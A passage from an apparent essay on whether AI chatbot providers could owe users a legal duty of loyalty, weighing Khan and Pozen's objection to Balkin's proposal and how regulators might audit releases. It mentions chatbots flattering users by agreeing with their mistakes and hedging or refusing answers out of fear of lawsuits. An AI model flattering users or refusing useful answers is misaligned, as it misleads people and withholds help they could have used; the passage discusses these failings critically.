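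Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal because company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that harms users. This objection is weaker for a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. It is also unclear what loyalty to users requires when someone asks for reassurance. Giving people what they want would permit flattery, while serving their welfare would require the provider to decide what is good for them. Fear of lawsuits could also lead providers to hedge or refuse to answer, which would hurt people who would have benefited from following the advice.

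Enforcement would be hard as well. The man who sold a sound car can't prove what an honest chatbot would have told him. A regulator could instead look at how the provider decided which versions to release, and audits would supply some of the evidence. A company would struggle to argue that it had put users first if it released a new version knowing that it agreed with 60% of users' mistakes, when the old one had agreed with 40%.
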